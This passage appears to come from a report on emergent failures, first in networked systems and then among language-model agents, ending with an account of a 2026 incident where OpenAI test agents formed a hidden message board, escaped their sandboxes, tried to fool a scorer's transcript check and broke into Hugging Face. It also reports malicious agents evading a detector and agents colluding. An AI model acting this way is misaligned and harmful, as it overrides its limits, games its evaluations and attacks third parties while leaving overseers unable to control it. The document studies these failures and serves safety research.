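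The pair also tends to grow, and larger clusters absorb other routers faster. A cluster of five routers has 0.5 seconds of work and a cycle of 30.5 seconds, so it falls 0.4 seconds further behind a lone router in every cycle. After about 75 cycles, or 38 minutes, it has fallen a full cycle behind and must have met and absorbed that router. A cluster of ten falls behind by 0.9 seconds per cycle and needs about 17 minutes.

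Small random variations in the timers work against synchronisation. If one router in a cluster sends its update early enough to finish before the others begin, it leaves the cluster. Clusters lose routers this way while also picking up others. Floyd and Jacobson found that a network goes through an abrupt "phase transition" as it grows, in which adding a single router can turn completely unsynchronised traffic into completely synchronised traffic. A team that had seen the network run smoothly before that addition would have had no warning of the change.

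The same could happen to agents that check a shared store. If 1,200 agents each check it once a minute at random moments, the store receives an average of 20 requests per second. If they all check at the same time, it still receives 1,200 requests per minute, but they all arrive in one second and none arrive in the next 59. Restarting all the agents after an outage, or scheduling them all on the hour, synchronises them immediately, without a mechanism as subtle as the routers'.

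The standard fix is to randomize the timers by a large enough amount. If two routers each have 0.1 seconds of work, a variation of a hundredth of a second would rarely separate them, but one of several seconds nearly always would. Floyd and Jacobson's remedy replaces each 30-second interval with a random one between 15 and 45 seconds. Engineers could instead run each timer on a fixed schedule, regardless of the router's work. Clusters could then no longer form through delays from that work, but routers that started in step would stay in step.

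### Overload that outlasts its cause

The harmful behaviour described so far lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes systems that stay broken after the problem that triggered the failure has gone. The paper distinguishes three states. A stable system recovers by itself from any temporary overload. A vulnerable system works normally but may not recover from an overload. A system in metastable failure stays overloaded and completes hardly any useful work, even after the trigger has gone.

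Retries are the most common cause of this condition. Suppose users send 700 requests per second to a server that can handle 1,000. If a client gets no answer within two seconds, it gives up on that attempt and sends the request again, up to three times. The server handles requests in the order they arrive. Now suppose the server freezes for five seconds.

| Time since the freeze began | Requests arriving per second | Queue at the end |
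|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | 700 | 1,400 |
| 2–4 seconds | 1,400 | 4,200 |
| 4–5 seconds | 2,100 | 6,300 |
| Server resumes; 5–6 seconds | 2,100 | 7,400 |
| After 6 seconds | 2,800 | Grows by 1,800 per second |

When the server resumes, the request at the front of the queue has waited five seconds. Its client abandoned it three seconds ago, but the server processes it anyway. Every later request in the queue also waits more than four seconds, so its client has given up before the server answers. Each user's request therefore fails four times, and demand settles at four times 700, or 2,800 per second. The server runs at full capacity, but none of its responses arrive in time. If the freeze had lasted only one second, the queue would have held 700 requests, none of them abandoned, and the server's spare capacity of 300 per second would have cleared it in under three seconds.

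The overload lasts only while the server works on requests that clients have already abandoned, so the figure of 2,800 doesn't by itself explain why it persists. If the server spent its capacity on requests whose clients were still waiting, it would satisfy up to 1,000 per second while users made only 700 new ones. The number of waiting users would then shrink, and the retries would stop.

The system can recover without removing the retries if the server refuses new requests whenever 1,500 are waiting. Nobody in the queue then waits longer than 1.5 seconds, so every answer arrives in time (assuming that refusing a request takes the server almost no work). Discarding expired requests has a similar effect. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines which queue sizes, arrival and service rates, and retry policies make such failures possible. It also defends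 retries as an excellent protection against brief faults, which is why few engineers would want to abolish them.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, derive a load below which a system is safe whatever happens to it:

safe load = normal capacity / (w_L × w_C)

w_L is the largest factor by which the system's own reactions can multiply its load, and w_C is the largest factor by which they can divide its capacity. In the example, w_L is 4 because each request can be tried once and retried three times, and w_C is 1, so the safe load is 250 requests per second. At 700 the server is vulnerable, even though it normally has 30% of its capacity to spare. With unlimited retries, no load is safe. Allowing one retry instead of three raises the safe load to 500. Limiting total retries to a tenth of first attempts raises it to 909, which would make this server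 safe.

Operators knowingly run vulnerable systems because running them safely would mean serving far fewer requests with the same hardware. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests per second. Adding a cache (a fast store of recent answers) that handles 90% of requests lets the service accept 3,000 per second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 reach the database and most of them time out. Answers that time out never get into the cache, so it stays empty and the database stays overloaded.

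When a system's load is between its safe level and its capacity, the outcome depends on how severe the disturbance is and how long it lasts. Huang and colleagues measured this on a database with three copies of its data. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The experimenters cut the processor time available to the main copy for a few seconds, restored it, and watched the system for a total of 500 seconds.

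| Requests per second | Cut in processor time | Length of cut | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | Recovered |
| 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Did not recover |
| 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | Recovered |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Recovered |

In the run that failed, clients made about 20,000 attempts per second, and only about 600 succeeded. A run that differed by just one second or two percentage points recovered completely. Operators therefore can't safely assume that a system that passes a stress test will survive a slightly harsher disturbance, though running it at a lower load does provide a safety margin.

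This kind of failure can also happen without retries. Huang and colleagues describe a core service at Twitter that failed during a test at peak load. As more requests waited, more data stayed in memory, so the program spent more time on garbage collection, the routine clearing of memory. This slowed the requests and lengthened the queue. The operators began turning traffic away about 35 minutes after the peak and later turned away more. Even with load more than 20% below its pre-peak level, the share of successful requests kept falling and recovered only when the operators restarted the service.

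Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common such failures are. They identified 21 and added the one at Twitter. At least four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages in the preceding decade were of this kind. In December 2021, for instance, a planned expansion overloaded an Amazon network, connections timed out, and the retries kept it overloaded. The incident lasted more than nine hours. Retries sustained over half of the failures in the collection, and operators had to turn traffic away to recover from a similar share. These proportions are rough, because severe incidents are more likely to be reported publicly and some reports were too vague for a firm diagnosis.

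Engineers' errors, including bugs they had overlooked, triggered about 45% of the incidents. Correcting the error does not end the incident, because by then the loop sustains itself. Operators have to reduce the load enough to stop it, add a great deal of capacity, or clear the queue by restarting.

Brooker (2021), an engineer, welcomed Bronson and colleagues' paper but thinks it overstates its novelty, since control engineers, hospital managers and operations researchers have long known about such problems. The main change is the effort to predict them. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) offers a simple model for deciding whether a system has a metastable state. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulators and programs that imitate the real service, so that an engineer can refine a model until it predicts when the service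 is vulnerable.

Another familiar remedy is for clients to wait longer after each failure, with some randomness so that they don't all return together. This can also go wrong, and Mogul gives an example from Ethernet. When two machines on an older Ethernet cable send at the same time, both messages are lost. Each machine then waits a random number of time slots, at first 0 or 1, and doubles the range after each further failure with the same message. Suppose machine A gets through first and immediately has another message to send. If it collides with B again, A chooses from 0 or 1 because its message is new, while B chooses from 0 to 3. A is now five times as likely as B to go first. If A succeeds and its next message also collides with B's, A becomes thirteen times as likely. One machine can therefore hold the cable for long stretches even though both follow the same rule.

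### Two controllers unaware of each other

Siri Fagernes and Alva Couch simulated two resource controllers that were unaware of each other, and the pair performed close to the optimum. Apparently, two controllers in one system don't always need a coordinator, although the conflict between the query tuner and the backup planner might suggest that they do.

Suppose a service is short of capacity, and two controllers each measure the whole shortage and correct a share g of it in every round. Together they correct 2g. The table shows the fraction of the original shortage left after one round, with a minus sign if the controllers have overshot.

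| Share g corrected by each | One controller alone | Two together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |

Two controllers with low gain reduce the error faster together than either does alone, even without communicating. At a gain of 0.8 each, the pair overshoots, but the error shrinks every round and the service settles. At 1.2, a single controller still removes four fifths of the error each round, so an engineer who tested either one separately would approve it, but the two together make the error 40% larger each round.

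If n controllers each correct a fraction g of the error they measure, the error shrinks only if n × g is below 2, so ten controllers must each correct less than a fifth of it. If the measurements are one round old, the limit drops to 1, and the pair with g = 0.8, which settled without the delay, now produces growing swings.

The calculation assumes that the service can get all the capacity it needs. Damping would not have resolved the conflict between the tuner and the planner, because the disk could not meet both demands and somebody had to decide which job mattered more. When there is enough capacity, a pair of controllers is likely to be harmless if their combined correction is modest, their measurements are recent, and neither responds to failure by demanding more.

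Another of Mogul's examples is a harmful interaction that network operators encountered between two routing rules. The first is route flap damping, in which routers stop using any route that changes too often, because a route that keeps failing and returning causes a stream of updates. The second is that when a route fails, routers try the remaining alternatives one after another and announce each attempt. A router further away can count the announcements from a single failure as repeated changes, so it may refuse a route that failed once and is working again.

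## How errors and goals spread among language-model agents

Language-model agents can change one another's tasks through messages, whereas Floyd and Jacobson's routers could delay one another's timers but not assign new tasks. A language model receives its instructions, its data and other agents' messages as the same kind of text, so a message from one agent can change what another treats as true or tries to do next. Mistakes, plans and requests for help can all spread through a group this way.

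### Error cascades

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, each agent builds on the result before it, and each step is right 99% of the time. If any mistake spoils the outcome, and mistakes are independent, the job succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The same arithmetic applies to one agent doing all 100 steps. But an agent that receives a wrong result from another agent usually hasn't seen how that result was produced, so it may have less reason to doubt the result.

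Checking makes the job much more likely to succeed. If a checker finds and corrects nine mistakes in ten, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the job succeeds 90% of the time. The position of the checks matters too. The table assumes a perfect check that sends the agents back to the previous check whenever it finds a mistake.

| Position of the check | Average steps worked | Average checks made |
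|---|---|---|
| After every step | 101 | 101 |
| After every tenth step | 111 | 11 |
| Only at the end | 273 | 3 |

All three arrangements end with a correct result, but the agents do nearly three times as much work when the only check is at the end. Checking after every tenth step is probably the best compromise here, unless a wrong step can do damage before the next check.

Real checkers are imperfect and may miss the same mistakes that the other agents make. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents with the same underlying model tend to make correlated errors, which defeats the purpose of asking several. If the model cannot recognise one in five of its own mistakes, 0.2% of steps stay wrong however many copies of it check the work, and the 100-step job succeeds at most 82% of the time.

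Agents also conform to one another. If each agent is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, three agents that independently reach the same answer are right 98% of the time. If two of them merely copied the first, the figure is still 80%, but a fourth agent reading the three answers may not be able to tell that they were copied. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) calls the end state "false consensus", which it defines as the share of the group that has adopted a false claim rising above a set level and staying there for several rounds. According to *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), dense links between agents spread both the false claim and the information that could correct it.

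Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined more than 200 records from teams of agents built with seven frameworks. Expert annotators read the records and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. When they tested the finished scheme, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The 14 kinds of failure fall into three categories. About 42% of the failures came from the system's design or specification, for example when an agent repeated finished steps or did not know when to stop. About 37% arose between agents, and about 21% came from missing or poor verification. In one failure between agents, a supervisor told another agent to log in with an email address. The second agent read in the documentation that the login required a phone number, but it did not tell the supervisor and tried the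 email address anyway.

These shares suggest that many failures in a team do not spread from one agent to another. A badly specified job can fail without any agent misleading another, and even the category of failures between agents includes cases where an agent acts against its own reasoning, which it could also do alone. The shares describe particular frameworks with the models of that time, so they may not hold for later systems. A later version of the dataset still uses nearly the same three categories, however. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes this version as having 1,642 records, labelled by a language model.

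Cemri and colleagues also found that an extra verification step raised one team's success rate by 15.6 percentage points. They warn against relying on verifiers alone, since many make only superficial checks. One team's chess program passed verification because its code compiled, although it did not enforce the rules of chess.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same scheme to teams that estimated probabilities. In one team, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The team committed to a confident answer. In another team, the agents criticised one another's estimates until a correct minority gave up its view. Criticism is a kind of checking, so more checking doesn't always help.

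However, agents do not always believe one another. *The Troy Moment* (2026) gave groups of agents software tasks that contained a contradiction and recorded what they posted on a shared board. Usually one agent posted a diagnosis, and the others inspected the code or the test before they endorsed the diagnosis or changed course. Agents can easily check a claim about code, but they may have no comparable way to check a message such as "the operators have approved this."

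### Recruitment

Other agents only have to believe a false claim for it to spread, but they have to act for a plan to spread. A branching process describes this kind of growth. If each participant brings in R others on average, one participant leads to successive rounds averaging R, R² and R³ recruits, and so on. If R is below 1, the rounds shrink, and the group started by one participant averages 1/(1 − R) members. If R is above 1, the group can keep growing.

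Chance can make the actual spread differ a good deal from the average, because the first few participants may recruit nobody. The table assumes that the number of recruits per participant follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, the usual choice for counts of independent events.

| R | Average final size of the group | Chance that recruitment dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100% |
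| 1.2 | No limit | 69% |
| 2 | No limit | 20% |

An operator whose agents have tried to organise twice and failed both times can't conclude that R is below 1, because two failures in a row would happen almost half the time even at R = 1.2.

R, the average number of agents that each agent recruits, depends on how many agents see a request and how likely each one is to join. If an agent writes privately to four others, each must join with a probability above 25% for recruitment to grow. If it posts the request where 1,199 others will read it, any probability above one in 1,199 is enough. Moving a request from private messages to a shared board therefore multiplies R by about 300 if each reader is still as likely to join.

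A group cannot grow forever, because fewer agents remain to recruit as it grows. If each member initially recruits two others on average (R = 2), that number falls to one once half the agents have joined. In the standard epidemic model, recruitment at R = 2 stops after reaching about 80% of the agents. An operator can bring R below 1 in this case by preventing slightly more than half of all recruitments, and the group then shrinks even if the operator does not find every member. On a shared board, deleting a request early may achieve this, since agents can keep joining in response to a request for as long as they can read it.

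Removing members is a weaker remedy if those who remain keep their memories. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), experimenters rewarded pairs of agents for colluding and then stopped the reward. The agents kept colluding, even after the experimenters told them the reward had ended. When the experimenters replaced one agent in a pair, the collusion persisted in the other. Once they restored the reward, collusion resumed between the remaining agent and its new partner, even if the new partner ran on a different model. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but a partial wipe often did not.

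### Joining thresholds

The branching model treats each decision to join separately, but an agent that ignores one participant may still follow twenty. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described such behaviour by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does.

His example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still start, but nobody would join because everyone else would need to see at least two people rioting.

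The two crowds are almost identical. Their average thresholds are 49.5 and 49.51, and a survey of how willing people were to riot would find almost no difference. The outcomes therefore don't show that the first crowd was violent and the second peaceful. Likewise, a group of agents' good behavior doesn't show that its members are disposed to behave well. If one faulty agent joins the stalled riot for no reason, the riot has two participants. That is enough for the two people with threshold 2 to join, and the riot then spreads to everybody.

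Language-model agents don't have fixed numerical thresholds. Their willingness to join probably depends on the wording of a request and on what else they have read. They also can't always tell how many participants there are, because one member who posts ten times on a board under different names may look like ten members. Thresholds are most useful here as a warning about tests, because adding or removing one agent can change the outcome, as adding one router did in Floyd and Jacobson's network.

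### Coordination through traces

Agents can also work together without addressing each other. Biologists call this stigmergy, a term from studies of termites, which build nests by responding to what other termites have already built. Following the theorist Francis Heylighen, *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) lists four components: an agent, a shared medium, a trace that the agent's action leaves in the medium, and a rule by which traces prompt further actions.

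In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) did not tell the agents that they had partners, unlike most researchers who run experiments on cooperation. Each run had four agents, each with a short arithmetic task and a place to store values. The instructions described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work, but all four agents used the same one, and two of them held halves of one problem.

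In one run, the first agent had to compute C_B, the sum of the digits of 861298, and report C_A times C_B. It could work out that C_B was 34, but it had neither C_A nor the number needed to compute it. Another agent worked out that C_A was 39 but could not compute C_B. Each agent found the shared store empty, saved the value it had computed under the name used in its task, and looked again. Each then saw the missing name in the list, read its value, and submitted the correct answer, 1,326.

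The table shows how often this happened with nine models. The study ran most models 50 times each and two of the Gemini models about twice as often, and it left out runs with technical failures.

| Model | Some agent read another's entry | Both halves of the pair answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
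| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

More capable models did not consistently coordinate more. Models differed mostly in whether they saved their intermediate result. In 493 of the 501 runs where another agent's entry was visible, at least one agent read it.

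Removing the sentence "check your workspace again before submitting" from the agents' instructions cut the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. Without it, the agents looked at the store once, found it empty and never looked again. An engineer might well add or remove such a sentence for reasons unrelated to coordination.

The design supports the claim that the store carried the information. When Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store with the same commands, the pair never succeeded in 50 runs. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description, without seeing the original code, and got the same result. The rebuilt version mostly agreed with the original, but GPT-5.4 mini coordinated less often and GPT-5.4 gave too many invalid replies to be measured. When the second researcher reworded the tasks,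 GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's entries in 41 of 50 runs but succeeded in only 13.

It is less clear that the agents meant to cooperate. The task named the missing value, so an agent that saw "C_A" in the list had an obvious reason to read it, whoever had put it there. The study counts reads and correct answers, which do not show whether an agent wrote an entry for another agent. Some reads were accidental. In the run described above, the other two agents had unrelated tasks but both chose the name "eighth_term" for their results, so one overwrote the other's result. The agent whose result was overwritten read the wrong number, recognised the mistake and submitted its own answer.

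That accident also shows how agents can end up using the same place without arranging it. The economist Thomas Schelling called the obvious choice in such cases a focal point. In his best-known example, two people must meet in a city without having agreed where. Copies of one language model, given similar tasks, may find the same name or file obvious because they are copies. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, lists this among several explanations for why agents seem to have agreed on something, and these are hard to tell apart. Another is that the model learned the habit from its training data.

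Larger groups of agents have made more use of shared spaces. Lütje's survey of recent cases describes agents at the UK AI Security Institute that turned a code repository into a message board and left one another instructions. In a controlled experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, a way of cheating on a test spread first through a shared library and then directly from agent to agent. They observed that agents can use a channel everyone can see to object to cheating as well as to spread it. If so, driving agents from an open board to a hidden one could remove a check on their behaviour.

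### Division of labour and leaders

Traces can also lead agents to divide up work. Suppose two agents watch a list of failing software tests. Agent A starts repairing when five tests are waiting, and agent B when twenty are. If A keeps up, the list never reaches twenty and B works on something else. A would look like the repair specialist, although nobody gave it that role and B would take over if A stopped. Biologists explain some division of labour in insect colonies this way. With language-model agents, these roles may then become more fixed, because A's record fills with notes about tests and others send it their questions.

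*Instant Software Factories* (2026) cites earlier findings that language-model agents with persistent shared files develop specialised roles. Its own system instead assigns roles in advance, with separate agents to find problems, fix them and review the fixes, plus a manager.

A leader might emerge through luck alone. Suppose two agents have each proposed a plan and have one follower each. Every newcomer picks an existing follower at random and joins the same plan. As the group grows, the split between the plans settles at a ratio determined by the early choices. Even if the two plans are equally good, there is a 50% chance that one of them ends up with at least three quarters of the group. The winning agent leads only in the sense that others adopt its plan, so it need not give orders. Removing it late may change little, since by then newcomers are copying its followers.

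A group of agents with a leader is not necessarily more dangerous than one without. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones, mostly using a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The malicious agents spread misinformation in one setting and promoted fraudulent products in the other. In one version, a leader followed the group's progress and broadcast tasks to the other members. In the leaderless version, members could recognise one another's posts and decided for themselves which to support.

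Over ten repetitions, the leaderless groups did more harm than the groups with a leader in both settings. Ren and colleagues measured harm by likes and reposts from ordinary agents and by the fraudulent sellers' sales and profits. They attribute the difference to leaderless agents exploring more ways of getting attention, while agents under a leader came to behave alike.

With the number of initial posts held constant, engagement with the malicious content also rose as the group grew from one agent to 100, though each additional agent eventually added less. A single malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation compared with none, and only groups of more than ten had a large effect. The suggested reason is that one agent's activity leads the network's recommendation system to promote the few posts that agent prefers, at the expense of the rest.

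The groups also adapted. Halfway through some runs, the experimenters put a warning on every malicious post. The warnings slowed the misinformation, and the agents responded by writing many more new posts in more careful language. In other runs, a GPT-4 detector examined the agents every ten time steps and banned those it judged malicious. The survivors saw the bans and imitated ordinary users, so the detector caught a falling share of them. Its accuracy fell only from about 95% to 91%, but accuracy is a poor measure here because 90% of the agents were harmless at the start, so a detector that flagged nobody would have been right 90% of the time.

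The experiment shows what agents can do together once they share a harmful goal, but it does not show that they would form such a group unprompted. The experimenters told each malicious agent that it belonged to a malicious group, how many partners it had, and that the group aimed to spread misinformation. A rogue group that emerged by itself would have to acquire its goal and members without this help. The group in the experiment was "leaderless" only in the sense that nobody assigned tasks during the run.

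### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues, whose report for the Cooperative AI Foundation supplied the term "emergent agency", sort failures among agents by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when competing shops agree to keep prices high.

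Some of the report's examples clearly show miscoordination, conflict or collusion. In its miscoordination experiment, one driving model was trained on American rules, which require drivers to pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. For conflict, the report cites a test in which language models shared resources such as fish in a lake. The best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Its example of collusion is the spread of pricing software among German petrol stations from 2017, which raised margins by 28% where two stations competed.

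The other evidence is harder to sort.

| Evidence | Agents' objectives | Did people want cooperation? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues' teams | The same | Yes | Miscoordination, or plain error |
| Ren and colleagues' malicious group | The same | No | Collusion |
| Abrahamsson and colleagues' pairs | Separate but compatible | The instructions did not say | Depends on the designers |
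| Synchronised routers | None in the ordinary sense | Yes | Does not fit |

Many of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded come from agents being bad at their jobs. Hammond and colleagues put such failures under risk factors, outside the three categories. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that fail "incompetently" from agents that fail "competently", by pursuing their own goals well at the expense of the system. Miscoordination can be either kind, and the two driving models miscoordinated even though both followed their rules perfectly.

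The correct answers from the pairs that shared a store would count as good teamwork if the designers had wanted the agents to find each other. The same reads and writes would count as collusion if the designers had meant to test each agent separately, yet the record of the store would be identical. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, accept this consequence and hold that effects have to be judged by the goal of the whole system.

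Collusion usually implies that the colluders gain something at another's expense. This is true of the agents in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), which set prices in simulated markets. When the experimenters refined the agents' instructions to increase profit, the agents colluded stably, including in markets they had not seen before. But Lütje found no work in economics or multi-agent research that defines collusion without a payoff, and agents that share notes in a store or on a board may gain nothing measurable. Agents may also agree to collude and then not do it, which *Colosseum* (2026) calls "collusion on paper". Agents' messages are therefore not enough to establish collusion, and a record of their actions is not enough without knowing what they were supposed to do.

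The classification still helps predict what will change as models improve. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, while conflict and collusion may get worse. GPT-6 Astra agents can solve a divided problem by saving a result and looking again, and the same habits would work equally well for agents whose operators wanted to keep them apart.

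## The OpenAI agent collective of May to July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 language-model agents at OpenAI took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing each agent on its own task and meant to keep them apart, but they found one another through a package store, an internal service from which agents download software.

Most of what outsiders know comes from two documents published on August 26. OpenAI's technical report describes the events from April to July and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents wrote and did during the week of the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control.

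### The May board

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, environments that limit what a program can reach. Many of the agents had no internet access but needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them a shared login to the package store. The login let them write to the store as well as read from it.

On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents that it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the store, failed, and left a file behind by accident. On May 12, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note in the store asking others to upload the file.

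From May 13, agents searching the store for other reasons found such notes and added their own. OpenAI calls the result an "emergent" message board. The shared login permitted everything the agents did on the board, so they did not need to break in.

Agents soon used the board to get around other limits. By May 26, some had reached the internet through the store, relying partly on information from the board. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the store. Their sustained heavy use of the store brought it down late on July 4.

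OpenAI took the store offline on July 5 and had a rebuilt version running early on July 6. The company removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the routes that agents had used to gain administrator rights, and restricted the requests they could make. The rebuilt store started empty, without the old messages. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

### The July board and the attack

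Agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online, and the first entry on a new board followed within 63 hours. This time they wrote messages as folder names.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI points out that the research model's training had overlapped with the May board. Emptying the store deleted the notes, but anything the model had learned from using them would have remained.

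Wijk and colleagues trace the main board to an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. The agent had concluded that the task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same store, and posted a request for ideas at about 23:00 UTC on July 8.

| Time | Agents posting or taking part | Material on the board |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours after that request | 53 | 1,188 messages |
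| 6 hours after | 76 | 1,953 messages |
| End of July 13 | About 1,200 | Over 70,000 messages and files |

Growth slowed within the first six hours, with 53 agents joining in the first three hours and 23 in the next three. Many more joined after OpenAI launched new batches of agents on July 10 and 11. A branching process describes this growth only loosely, because newcomers generally found the board themselves while looking for a way around their own tasks. The agents that joined were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Even if the total were only 20,000, 1,200 agents would be 6% of it.

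On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed online and posted them to the board. Early on July 11, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose internal data. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines, and in under 13 hours they had administrative access to several groups of machines. They also copied private data and source code.

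Wijk and colleagues examined the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. Over 90% of them joined the attack, although some may have contributed only briefly, and they made up at least 480 of the roughly 700 attackers. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% during July 11. This resembles a threshold cascade, but the agents may also have been responding separately to the same news that the attack worked.

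The 90% figure applies to agents that had already chosen to use an unauthorised board and stay there for hours, so we can't infer from it how many of OpenAI's other agents would have joined if they had found the board.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect some outside process ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

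### Impossible tasks and a shared mistake

The agents on the July board came from ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a flag, a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some of the flaws cannot be used this way, so those tasks have no honest solution.

The test included 198 tasks that no model OpenAI tested had ever solved, despite many attempts. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. An unsolved task may still be possible, but according to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way.

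OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to end up on the board. Persistence made matters worse because an agent that gives up early on an impossible task stops before searching the store.

Agents went looking for help because their tasks were impossible, and they had a reason to work together because they shared an automated scorer. A trick for one task is usually useless for another, but a general way to fool the scorer would let every agent pass, whatever its task.

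Within hours of the first message, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check their transcripts, the records of what they wrote and did, to see whether they had used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not included. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

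This is a damaging example of the correlated errors discussed earlier, because agents running the same model read the same paper and drew the same wrong conclusion. The obvious test was to submit a flag and see whether it passed, but submitting ended an agent's run, so it could not tell the others the result.

The mistake also led agents on the board to volunteer for several experiments that required them to risk their own tasks so that others could learn something. An agent that had seen its flag believed the scorer would now disqualify it, which the agents called being "poisoned", and so it thought it had little to lose. One poisoned agent that still had a very large budget left wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Other agents pressed those with little budget left to take part.

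Some of these experiments produced results that no agent could have obtained alone. Several agents arranged for information about scoring to reach the board after they had submitted and stopped running. One of them revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. This fits the definition of emergence well, because a single agent in a sealed sandbox cannot learn anything from what happens after its run ends.

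Self-interest does not fully explain why agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for recruitment. Each agent could receive more than one label.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
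| Shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these labels closely, so the smaller differences mean little. But nearly every agent had a reason related to its own score, while only about a fifth mentioned helping others. Agents also shared discoveries that brought them no visible benefit, and the investigators noticed none that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

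OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of collaborating came partly from training. It trains its models to exchange information through an official tool, and the behaviour seems to have carried over to settings where the tool was switched off. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

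### Coordinators without a commander

About ten hours after the July board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the newcomer started assigning work to other agents. Wijk and colleagues call the newcomer PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had them remove part of the agent's name.

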